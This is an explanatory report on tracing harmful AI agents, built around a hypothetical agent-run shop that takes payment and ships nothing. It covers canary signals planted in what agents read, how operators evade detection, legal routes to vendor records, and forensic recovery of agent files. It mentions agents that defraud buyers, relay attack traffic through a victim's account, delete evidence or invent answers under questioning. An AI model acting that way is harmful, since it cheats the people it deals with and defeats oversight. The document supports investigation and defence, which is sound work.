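One method places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the canary ends up in the model vendor's log next to an account. Watermarks in AI-generated text may show which model wrote a message, but they can't identify the account, because thousands of customers can use the same model.

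An "authority" runs the search on the victims' behalf. It could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another accountable organisation. For the shop, the search might go like this:

1. An investigator posing as a buyer writes to the shop's chat and mentions a newly invented return code, RMA-4K7X2P.
2. The agent answers at 14:03. The investigator adds two minutes on either side, to allow for delays and for clocks that disagree.
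3. The authority sends the code and the time window to each participating vendor, and each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. A vendor that finds the code now knows the session and the account. It can warn or suspend the customer, preserve the records, or report the match to the authority, which would need legal process to get the account holder's name.

The vendor runs the entire search itself, so the authority never sees other customers' sessions. The time window also keeps the work small, because the vendor has to check only the sessions that were active at 14:03, rather than the whole log.

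This works for the shop because anyone can write to it. Some agents only initiate contact, so the authority has to guess where they will go next and plant the signal there. For example, an agent working through a company's staff list will probably write to the next person on it. A trap in the page or file records when the agent reads it. A wrong guess wastes effort but doesn't implicate anyone. On a public page, however, a stranger's AI assistant might read the same code and put it in an innocent customer's log. The site could avoid this by showing each visitor a different code.

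Planting a signal also requires an agent that is still running, which rules out cases like MJ Rathbun's, where the operator deleted everything. However, Chocron and colleagues say that any passage the agent read can serve as a signal, even if nobody planted it, as long as it is long enough and unique within the time window. A buyer who saved a complaint about order 58213 and a missing brass lamp already has such a passage. The vendor could search for that text weeks later if it still had the log. This may be the most useful version of the method for ordinary fraud, because nobody has to plant anything in advance.

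### Exact strings and properties of meaning

A code like RMA-4K7X2P is an exact string, and its six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations. Even if each of 50,000 other sessions contained a random code of the same form, the chance of any match would be about 1 in 43,000. In the tests, the search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a server's response.

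However, an exact string may not reach an agent's model intact. A telephone agent's speech recognition may transcribe a code incorrectly, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it to its model. A string is also of little use against an operator who is trying not to be traced.

The alternative is to plant properties of meaning or form, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a message or the layout of a web page. These usually survive summarizing or transcription. A single property is very weak evidence, since many callers are angry, for example, so the authority secretly draws a random set from a longer list. The list for conversations had 30 properties, which allows 142,506 sets of five. A language model works the chosen properties into the text. At the vendor, an automated classifier counts how many of the five appear in each session, and a session matches if it shows at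 least three or four, depending on the setting.

### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tried this in three settings. For web agents, they marked pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For conversation, they generated 200,000 twelve-turn chats with a small Qwen model. For cyber agents, they built an agent that attempts fifteen hacking exercises on isolated servers, each with a hidden code to find. The table gives the results for sets of five properties when nobody tried to evade the search.

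| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions recovered | Unmarked sessions falsely matched | Unmarked sessions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | about 200,000 |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The conversation result has the best support, although the chats were synthetic. The cyber test had so few sessions that its true false-match rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. In the web and cyber tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text in which to find the properties and may have inflated the recovery rates somewhat. None of the tests used a vendor's real logs.

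A vendor can accept lower recovery in exchange for fewer false matches, or the reverse. On web pages, requiring all five properties cut false matches from 10.6% to 2.0% but lowered recovery to 86.3%. In conversations, planting nine properties and requiring six reduced false matches to 0.20%, with 79% recovery.

Recovery drops sharply in some settings when an operator who knows the method resists it, with the largest drop in conversations. Resistance also tends to make the agent worse at its work, and in the hacking exercises, resisting agents solved far fewer challenges. But the researchers measured that loss with different numbers of planted properties from those in the table, so it isn't clear how much performance an operator would have to give up to escape a particular search. A fraudulent shop could probably tolerate a clumsier agent, since it doesn't need to keep its customers.

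### How many innocent customers would match

A false-match rate of 1.5% sounds low, but the vendor applies it to every session in the window. Suppose 50,000 sessions were active and one of them was the shop's:

50,000 × 0.015 = 750

The vendor would have about 750 innocent candidates and, most likely, the right one. A candidate picked at random would have roughly a 0.13% chance of being the shop. At the web setting's rate of 10.6%, there would be about 5,300 innocent candidates.

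The authority could then run a second test with a newly drawn set of properties and keep only the sessions that match both times:

750 × 0.015 ≈ 11

The shop's session would pass both tests about 93% of the time (0.964²). A third test would leave an average of 0.17 wrong sessions and keep the right one about 90% of the time.

These figures hold only if the errors are independent, meaning that an innocent session that matched once is no more likely than any other to match again. That is doubtful, because a long, rambling chat shows many of the 30 properties and so could match many different sets. If half of the 750 matched again, 375 would remain, and if all of them did, the second test would rule out none. A vendor could measure the rate of repeat matches in advance by running pairs of tests on sessions it knows to be innocent.

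Vendors should also compare sessions rather than accounts. An account with 100 active sessions has about a 78% chance of at least one false match in a single test (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰). A large business would therefore appear on nearly every list, even if its agents had done nothing wrong.

A match on meaning justifies a closer look at a session, but suspending an account on that basis alone would be reckless. A reviewer who opens the session can usually tell whether it concerns a shop that sells lamps. However, the reviewer would be reading innocent customers' conversations, so there is good reason to search for an exact string first.

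Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties, limit how many each party can make, log every request for audit and review matches before acting. They also want the threshold for a match to depend on the consequences for someone wrongly matched. These rules matter because the same method could help a government find out whose agents had read a banned article. A vendor that operates in many countries would have to decide which governments count as authorised, and the protocol assumes that requests have a legitimate basis.

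### Following network traces to a machine

If no vendor finds the signal, the agent may be running an open-weight model on a rented or private machine. Or the vendor might not take part in the scheme, or the agent might have dropped the code from a summary. Many companies host open-weight models for others, so knowing that the agent runs on one, such as Qwen, wouldn't rule out a vendor.

The investigator then needs the agent's network address. A server's log normally records the address and time of each visit, and public registries show which internet provider or cloud host holds the address. That company can look up which customer was using it. The recorded time must be accurate to the second, because a cloud host may give the same address to someone else minutes later. If an internet provider puts many households behind one address, as some do, the investigator also needs the port number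 to tell their connections apart.

The shop's buyers have only its web address, which leads to a web host and a domain seller, each with a paying customer on file. Public logs of security certificates may reveal other sites, because one certificate can cover several domain names. If the same operator runs other shops, one of them may have been set up less carefully and be easier to trace.

The website and the agent may be on different machines. To find the agent's machine, the investigator could send the shop a link to a photo of a damaged lamp. If the agent opens the link, the server holding the photo records the IP address of the request. Chocron and colleagues use the same kind of trap to time a reading, and it works whether or not a vendor hosts the model.

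However, an address can mislead investigators because it may belong to a proxy (a service that relays other people's traffic) or to someone whose machine an intruder has taken over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face relayed traffic through another party's account, so the address alone pointed to a victim.

### Customer checks at cloud hosts

An address that leads to a cloud host is only useful if the host knows its customer. Some hosts ask for little more than an email address and a payment. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The proposal was based on a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rent American servers.

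According to the National Law Review, providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment, and the network addresses used to reach the account. They would also have had to identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers. The network addresses would have been especially useful to an investigator because they can show where the operator connected from, even if the agent's traffic shows only the rented server.

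The proposal's definition of cloud services also included proxy services, content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their visitors) and domain name resolution. Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the definition "expansive" for this reason in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Many network traces end at proxies, so covering them would have helped. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, providers would also have certified their identification programmes every year, and the department could have inspected those programmes when investigating misuse.

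*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the rule's aim but argued that its measures would be ineffective, create privacy risks for customers and make American providers less competitive. The first objection has some merit. The rule covered only foreign customers, so a fraudster could claim to be American unless providers checked everyone. A determined fraudster could also rent from a host abroad.

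The Commerce Department's proposed rule requiring identity checks on foreign cloud customers seems to have stalled. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, describes it as proposed and not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation closed on April 29, 2024. The department does not appear to have formally withdrawn the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of ways to monitor AI hardware, treats the checks as an existing American requirement, but the 2023 executive order it cites only told the department to propose them.

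The US government has since acted on a narrower problem. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover using a computer remotely through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 changes part of that position. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

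Data centres will have to learn more about their largest customers, but this will rarely help to trace an agent. The requirement has a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while many open-weight models run on a single server with eight chips.

Billing records can be useful even without an identity check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that would calculate each cloud customer's computing from records the host already has:

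computing used = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Eight chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% for 30 days, would perform about 8.3 × 10²¹ operations. A harmless chatbot on the same server could produce the same figure, so the audit would show how much computing a customer used but not its purpose. Hosts would report only twice a year, and a customer could hide its total use by spreading work over several hosts unless the hosts shared information. The dates and payments behind the calculation are more useful to an investigator than the total, because they could show, for example, that the server's rental began the day before the shop opened.

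### What remains untraceable on private hardware

An operator who runs an agent on their own machine needs neither a model vendor nor a cloud host. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* acknowledges that cloud records don't cover such machines. A good gaming computer can run a smaller open-weight model, and nobody keeps a register of who owns one.

The internet connection is then the best technical lead. If the agent connects directly from a house, the internet provider can often identify the subscriber. If it connects through a relay that keeps no records, investigators cannot trace the connection any further, even by searching a vendor's data. The remaining leads are the shop's domain, its payments and the businesses it dealt with.

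Planting a code can still be worthwhile, although it can't lead police to the agent's computer. The agent may copy the code into its memory files or logs, where it could remain for months. If police later seized a computer and found RMA-4K7X2P on it, they would have strong evidence that the machine had handled the shop's chat, because the investigator invented the code and gave it only to the shop.

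### Whether ordinary methods can keep up

Chocron and colleagues argue that ordinary methods can solve single cases but can't keep up with the volume, and they draw a comparison with computer security. Reports of software flaws to the main public catalogue rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST, which adds details to each report, processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Its backlog still grew, and it now chooses which flaws to handle according to risk. The comparison is loose. If anything, it understates the problem for investigators, whose cases take longer and can require a court order or a foreign bank's help. Their other evidence is weaker. The consultancy Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025, but the number of agents is a poor guide to how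 many will do harm.

They are probably right about volume, but they are too optimistic about individual cases, since even a patient investigator with a large budget may fail to trace an agent that runs on private hardware behind a good relay.

Their own method would help more with some kinds of signal than with others. Reviewing 750 candidates at five minutes each takes more than 62 hours, while reviewing 11 takes about an hour. With a thousand incidents a month, reviewing even 11 candidates per incident would take about six people working full-time. An exact string normally leaves one candidate, so vendors could handle those searches in bulk. The method would therefore save the most time in tracing careless or unlucky operators, who have no reason to hide, and the least in tracing professional fraudsters.

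Tracing could still save a lot of work in the shop case. If a vendor matched one buyer's saved complaint to an account, it could search that account for the other 199 orders, which would combine two hundred $90 complaints into one $18,000 case. The vendor could also suspend the account that afternoon, before anyone had learned the operator's name.

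## Obtaining records by legal compulsion

Even after a model vendor matches a buyer's complaint to the shop's account, it cannot simply show the police what the account holder wrote. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars communications and computing providers from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications, as Colorado Lawyer explains. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, authorities must meet stricter requirements to compel disclosure of more revealing records.

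| Step | What it would get in the shop case | Who approves it | What the authorities must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | A saved copy, which stays with the vendor | Nobody outside the agency | Nothing |
| Subpoena | The operator's name, payment details, session times and network addresses | Often the agency or a grand jury | Usually only relevance |
| Court order | Other account records, without the conversations | A judge | Specific facts that make the records relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
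| Warrant | Instructions, chats and the model's replies | A judge | Probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime |

### Preserving the records

The police can send a preservation request on the day they hear of the shop. For the next 90 days, the vendor must keep the records it already has, and for another 90 if the police ask again. A request cannot bring back chats that the vendor has deleted. If the operator's contract says the vendor stores no conversations, there may be little to preserve beyond the account details.

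Even 180 days can be too short. If the police ask the vendor on June 1 to preserve its records and renew the request in time, the vendor may delete them after November 28. Suppose the police need the shop's file from a foreign domain seller before they can justify a warrant, and the request to the other government takes six months. The file would arrive on December 1, three days after the vendor's duty to keep the records ended.

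No judge reviews these requests. Dincer and Mulvey (2019), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that the requests force companies to copy private messages for up to half a year without the police having to meet any standard of suspicion. This objection is stronger against the renewal than against the first request, because the first 90 days should usually give the police enough time to get a judge's approval.

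### Getting the account holder's name

With a subpoena, the police can get the customer's name and address, session times, network addresses and means of payment, including any card or bank account number. The payment details are probably the most useful, because an operator can invent a name but somebody still has to pay the vendor.

The Act doesn't require the authorities to tell the customer about a subpoena for these details, but the vendor may still notify the customer. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI notifies users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids it or an exceptional case, such as an emergency, justifies not telling them (OpenAI, 2026). A warned operator could wipe the shop's server within minutes, so prosecutors can ask a court to forbid the vendor from telling the customer.

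The Foundation for American Innovation points out that such secrecy orders can be indefinite, and that the government routinely seeks them with boilerplate justifications. A bipartisan bill, the NDO Fairness Act, would limit the orders' scope and duration. In the shop case, a few months of secrecy would give the police time to collect the records, and the operator could then challenge the demand.

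These demands are becoming more common. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 (Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*) and 794 in the first half of 2026, 146 of them for content (OpenAI, *Trust & transparency*). Companies don't always comply. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests and 83% of content requests. Anthropic received 22 requests in the same period and disclosed data in response to nine.

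### Getting the conversations

The operator's standing instructions would show whether anyone told the agent to ship nothing. The police would normally need a warrant to read them, although the law behind this requirement is still unsettled for AI.

The Stored Communications Act is older than the web, but Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it covers AI models. Courts have treated the data people send to websites as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and an instruction to a model resembles a search query. Lawyers on a conference panel reached a similar view but acknowledged that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated (Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*).

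The Act's text also lets the authorities obtain some older content with a subpoena if they notify the customer. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the content of stored emails. OpenAI also requires a warrant for content.

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but under the "third-party doctrine", people generally lose their claim to privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to apply the doctrine to a week of phone location records, because such records reveal a lot about a person and are hard to avoid creating.

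On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to two hours of location data from Google in *Chatrie v. United States*. The majority compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them.

Chat logs are not location data, though, and Best Lawyers argues that *Warshak* more directly supports requiring a warrant. In a January 2026 copyright ruling, however, Judge Sidney Stein wrote that ChatGPT users had weaker privacy interests than people on a wiretapped phone call, because they had voluntarily given their words to a company that kept them.

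Agents complicate the question because they pass information on. The panel warned that a user who relies on layers of agents and third-party plug-ins might find it harder to claim privacy, since so many companies can see the data. The shop's operator would have little basis to object if a buyer gave the police their own chat, but would have a stronger claim to privacy over the standing instructions, which the buyers never saw.

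### Warrants that start with a piece of text

The first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data resembled the search for the shop's account. Investigators knew an administrator of child abuse websites only by his username. He had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT conversations, including one where he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025, federal authorities obtained a warrant that identified the account by that question, its approximate date and ChatGPT's replies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). It required OpenAI to provide the user's name, session history and network addresses, among other data, and OpenAI complied by providing a spreadsheet.

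Pfefferkorn considered this warrant narrow enough because it was very unlikely that two people had entered the same text and received the same long replies. The FBI also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's instructions to Grok, xAI's model, but in that case it already knew whose account it wanted.

Police use a reverse warrant to search data for a suspect they have not yet identified, and it can easily cover innocent people. In *Chatrie*, police asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres of a robbed credit union in the half hour before and after the robbery. Google first gave them data without names. The police narrowed the list, received two hours of movements for the remaining phones, and then got three names. Google received its first request of this kind in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

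The Supreme Court did not decide whether that warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled it unconstitutional because no judge supervised each narrowing step. In 2024 another appeals court had rejected such warrants altogether. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the validity of reverse warrants based on what users type is also undecided.

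In the shop's case, a search for RMA-4K7X2P or for the complaint about order 58213 would probably be as specific as the Sherlock Holmes warrant. A search by meaning, such as one for an angry caller, would be less specific, and its 750 innocent matches would expose hundreds of people whom the police had no individual reason to suspect. It would also conflict with OpenAI's requirement that a request "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue".

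A judge could reduce the risk by dividing the warrant into stages. The warrant would specify the text to search for and the time window, and the vendor would first report only how many sessions matched. If there was one match, the police could return to the judge and ask for the name. If there were 40, they would have to find a more distinctive text. Once the case ended, the vendor would delete its list of the other matches and notify everyone whose conversations were read.

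These limits have to work before the search because remedies afterwards are weak. Courts often admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant, and the Stored Communications Act does not require courts to exclude evidence when police violate it. Pell and her co-author Rick Salgado propose adding an exclusion remedy, along with more notice to users.

Google eventually moved location histories onto users' phones, so it can no longer answer these warrants. Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to learn from that experience and to reject overbroad demands early. If vendors likewise stored chats only on customers' machines, they would protect their users well, but the operator would hold the only copy of the shop's sessions.

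### When the records or the company are abroad

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce records they control, wherever they store them. A vendor in California therefore can't refuse a warrant just because its server is in Dublin.

A vendor has 14 days to challenge a demand for content if it believes that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that compliance could break the law of a country with a CLOUD Act agreement, such as Britain or Australia. The court then weighs both countries' interests, the customer's ties to the United States and the importance of the evidence. The agreements also let each country's authorities send certain orders directly to providers in the other.

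Which company serves the customer also affects how investigators can get the records. OpenAI Ireland provides ChatGPT to people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its policy generally requires foreign authorities to obtain Irish legal process through their governments. An American prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's American company controls the records anyway, but the outcome would depend on how the two companies share data.

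Within the European Union, the e-Evidence Regulation has provided a faster route since August 18, 2026. An authority in one country can send an order directly to a provider's representative in another, even if the data is outside the EU. The provider normally has 10 days to answer, or 8 hours in an emergency, and risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it does not comply.

For any criminal offence, a prosecutor can order a provider to hand over details that identify a user. For content, a judge must approve the order, the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the issuing authority must usually notify the provider's host country, which can object. A preservation order lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30.

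German police investigating the shop could therefore get an answer in days instead of months, but the regulation may not cover every business whose records they need. It excludes financial services, so police would need another procedure for the payment firm. It covers data-processing services only if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot that saves a user's conversations fits that description better than a vendor that runs model calls for a shop's software and deletes them after 30 days. An order for content from an American vendor could conflict with the Stored Communications Act. The vendor could then object, and a court in the issuing country would have to resolve the conflict.

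### Suspending the account

The Stored Communications Act lets the authorities obtain records but doesn't authorize them to close an account. The quickest way to close one is usually through the vendor's own terms, because a vendor that finds a fraud can suspend the customer without a court order. If the vendor refuses, federal prosecutors can ask a civil court to stop a continuing fraud, and the court's order can also bind businesses that knowingly help the defendant defy it.

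Suspension warns the operator, so it should come after preservation, and ideally after the police have the customer's details. But each day of delay may bring new buyers. If the shop takes ten orders a day, a week's delay costs another 70 people a total of $6,300. In that case the police should accept the risk of losing some evidence and ask for suspension as soon as the vendor confirms that it has saved the records.

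Suspension may not stop the shop for long. MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several companies, and a fraudulent shop could switch vendors in minutes. If the shop is honest but badly run, suspension also stops the agent from sending refunds.

### What buyers can obtain in a lawsuit

The 200 buyers can't use the Stored Communications Act's preservation procedure, because only government bodies can. They could sue the unknown operator and ask the court for a subpoena to identify them. But OpenAI (2026) asks civil litigants for information that identifies the account, such as an email address, and warns that a name or network address alone may not be enough. Because the buyers have only their chats, they would need the court to order a search for that text, or the police to find the account first.

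Civil courts can order companies to preserve records on a large scale. In The New York Times' copyright case, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to preserve and set aside ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Common Dreams describes the order as covering a vast number of user logs. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September, but in January Judge Stein upheld an order requiring it to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

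Few of those users had anything to do with the lawsuit. A preservation order for one shop's account would be far less intrusive, and the buyers' lawyers should request it in their first filing.

Records that one side obtains may also become public. OpenAI asked a federal court to seal the ChatGPT conversations of the person who carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, citing the Stored Communications Act among its reasons. The judge refused, with narrow exceptions, according to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026).

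If the buyers find the operator, California's AB 316 bars the operator from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm on its own. Baker McKenzie notes that a defendant can still dispute causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much of the blame belongs to others. The operator might admit that the agent took the money but blame a supplier who ran out of lamps. To answer that, the buyers would need the supplier's messages and proof that the agent kept selling afterwards.

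AB 316 does not require anyone to keep those records or hand them over, and it does not help to prove that the defendant ran the agent. Similarly, under a federal law from 2000, a contract made through an "electronic agent" can bind a person only if the agent's action is legally attributable to that person. The buyers would still have to establish that link from account records, payments and credentials.

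### Privilege for AI conversations

A privilege lets someone withhold confidential communications from a court. The best-known privilege covers conversations with a lawyer for legal advice. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for litigation. An operator might invoke either to withhold conversations with an AI model about the shop's legal problems.

In the leading case, *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read a defendant's conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, had used Claude to develop a defence after learning that he was the target of a fraud investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents from his home that recorded these conversations. Attorney-client privilege didn't protect them because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' conversations,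 train on them and disclose them to others. The work product doctrine didn't apply because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff said that the answer on privilege might have been different if they had.

Two other federal courts protected AI material that people without lawyers had prepared for their own civil cases. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, explain that one court called AI programs "tools, not persons", so using them did not count as disclosing the material to an opponent. The other court protected the plaintiff's preparation but ordered him to name the AI tools he had used. A Texas court also recognised a privilege for ChatGPT conversations in a commercial dispute, according to גיל (2026), in *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*, published in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

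Critics of *Heppner* mostly attack its reasoning about privacy policies. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with the result but point out that Google's and Microsoft's office software has similar terms. Taken literally, the ruling could expose any document a client writes online. It would also do the most harm to clients who use AI to translate for their lawyer because they cannot afford an interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour. Langan and colleagues reply that AI tools differ from office software because a model that trains on a conversation might later reproduce part of it for someone else. That risk seems small, and it disappears if the vendor doesn't train on the conversation.

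Some people want a new privilege for AI conversations in general. SOFX's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Used in Lawsuits, OpenAI CEO Warns* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared them to talks with a therapist or lawyer. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and fear of disclosure might stop them from seeking help. Rakoff adopts the opposing argument that existing privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline.

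A general privilege for conversations with AI models would be a serious mistake in the case of agents. Every instruction to an agent is a conversation with a model, so an operator could use the privilege to hide an order to take customers' money and ship nothing. A narrower rule could protect what people prepare for their lawyer, or for their own case if they have no lawyer, without protecting instructions to carry out business. Courts would need someone neutral to separate the two, because one session may contain both a legal question and an order for goods.

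### Who answers for a company with no staff

A subpoena to Harbour Goods, the Delaware company behind the shop in the earlier example, orders it to produce its records. Normally an employee would collect them. If an AI agent does all the company's work, the court has to find a person who can collect them.

*Braswell v. United States* (1988) helps investigators when at least one human is involved. Braswell, the president and sole shareholder of a company, objected that handing over its records would incriminate him. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination doesn't cover companies, and a person who keeps a company's records holds them on its behalf. However, prosecutors may not tell the jury that this person produced the records.

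The Court left open what should happen if the jury would inevitably guess who produced the records, for example because the company has only one employee and officer. A company with one human and an AI agent would raise that question. Under an older case, *Curcio v. United States* (1957), records custodians have to produce what they hold, but they can refuse to testify about the location of missing records if the answer would incriminate them. A human owner of Harbour Goods might therefore have to hand over the agent's files without having to say who deleted the others.

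When a company has no human staff, serving a subpoena is easier than getting an answer. Harbour Goods has a registered agent in Delaware, and courts sometimes accept unusual methods of service, as when a US regulator served papers on Ooki DAO through a website's chat box. The court can then order anyone who controls the records to produce them, such as an owner who has the server password. The human contact in Delaware's draft bill would be an obvious candidate. If nobody has access, the court can fine the company for contempt, but a fine won't produce the files, so investigators will have to rely on the vendor, the cloud host and the payment firm.

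A court cannot currently order an agent to disclose anything as it would a witness, because an agent is not a legal person, so it has no duty to obey and the court has no way to punish it. The court can order the company to make the agent export its files, or to let an examiner do so. The examiner should copy the files before questioning the agent, because the agent may invent an answer or change its memory while producing one.

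Sending the subpoena to an address that the agent reads is risky. The agent might forward the demand to the owner, comply at once, or delete the files. In federal civil cases, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. It isn't clear whose intent would count if the agent deleted the files on its own. A preservation order that names a human would reduce this uncertainty.

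### What regulators can demand

Regulators can start investigating before they know of a particular crime, and they often want to know how a vendor tests and controls its models. Fortune (2026) reported that several American states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 about the safety of ChatGPT's users.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission similar powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, with access to the model through its API or to the source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2, 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some vendors also admit outside evaluators voluntarily, but they can end those arrangements.

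The Commission has to explain the legal basis and purpose of a request for information, and the information must help it assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission could ask how a vendor tested the model for fraud, but it couldn't use the power to collect evidence against one shop. National authorities can obtain documentation and logs only for high-risk systems, which wouldn't normally include the shop's agent.

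Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced on October 8, 2026 that it had made enquiries about recent tests of AI agents. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that it contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO has not found anyone in breach. It also opened a six-week call for evidence to inform guidance and a statutory code on agents.

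If the ICO needs more than voluntary answers, it can issue an information notice, which the recipient must obey, or an assessment notice, which can require access to premises and equipment. These powers cover any organisation subject to British data protection law. They could cover the shop if it sold to people in Britain, because it holds their names and addresses. But the ICO would first have to find out where to send the notice.

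## Reconstructing what the agent did from its files and logs

An examiner who receives a vendor's session records, or the server an agent ran on, still has to work out what the agent did and on whose instructions. Suppose a warrant in the shop case produces both, and the server runs OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Gruber and Hilgert studied.

### What to preserve first

Some evidence disappears within seconds, so examiners start with whatever they will lose soonest. On an ordinary computer, that means the contents of memory come first and archives last. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an order for AI systems, from the most fleeting evidence to the most stable:

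1. The memory of the AI chips, which may change within a single request
2. The full text that the software assembled for one model call
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. The main memory of the machine running the agent
5. Logs of requests to the model and its responses
6. Document collections that the agent searches
7. The agent's memory files and its records of tool calls
8. The model itself
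9. The training data and the history of how the developer built the model

Chip memory, assembled text and traffic in transit are usually lost unless somebody was already recording them. The model and its training data last much longer, but the developer normally holds them. The people first affected by an incident therefore often can't get the evidence that best explains it. In the shop case, investigators can realistically try to recover the server's memory, the vendor's logs and the agent's own files.

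OpenClaw writes runtime logs to a temporary folder. It deletes log files older than 24 hours when the logging program starts or its settings change. An agent that has run for a month without a restart may still have a month of logs, but an examiner who restarts it would delete nearly all of them. OpenClaw also keeps a list of the sub-agents it has started, and by default it removes entries for finished sub-agents after about an hour.

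The safest course is usually for the cloud host to pause the virtual machine and save its memory and disk together, because a running agent can rewrite its own files and delay can change the evidence. The examiner then records a hash of the saved copy and works only on duplicates, so the defence can later check that nobody altered the saved copy.

### What OpenClaw leaves on a disk

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time and copied the whole disk after each one. They compared each copy with the previous one to see which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed. An examiner who has only the final state of a disk can use the resulting catalogue to decide where to look.

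Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five classes.

| Class | Examples in OpenClaw | Question in the shop case |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning text or summaries from the model | Why did the agent keep selling? |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, permissions, choice of model, persona files | Could it order lamps at all? |
| Knowledge | Daily notes, long-term memory, search index | Did it know that the supplier had run out? |
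| Communication | Messages, attachments, linked chat accounts | Who wrote to it, and from which account? |
| Actions | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs, sub-agent tasks | Did it ever place an order? |

The richest source is the session transcript, which contains the messages, reasoning and tool calls. Transcripts can also survive deletion. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but leaves the transcript on the disk, adding "deleted" and the time of deletion to the file's name. This would not have helped with MJ Rathbun, whose operator deleted the whole virtual machine.

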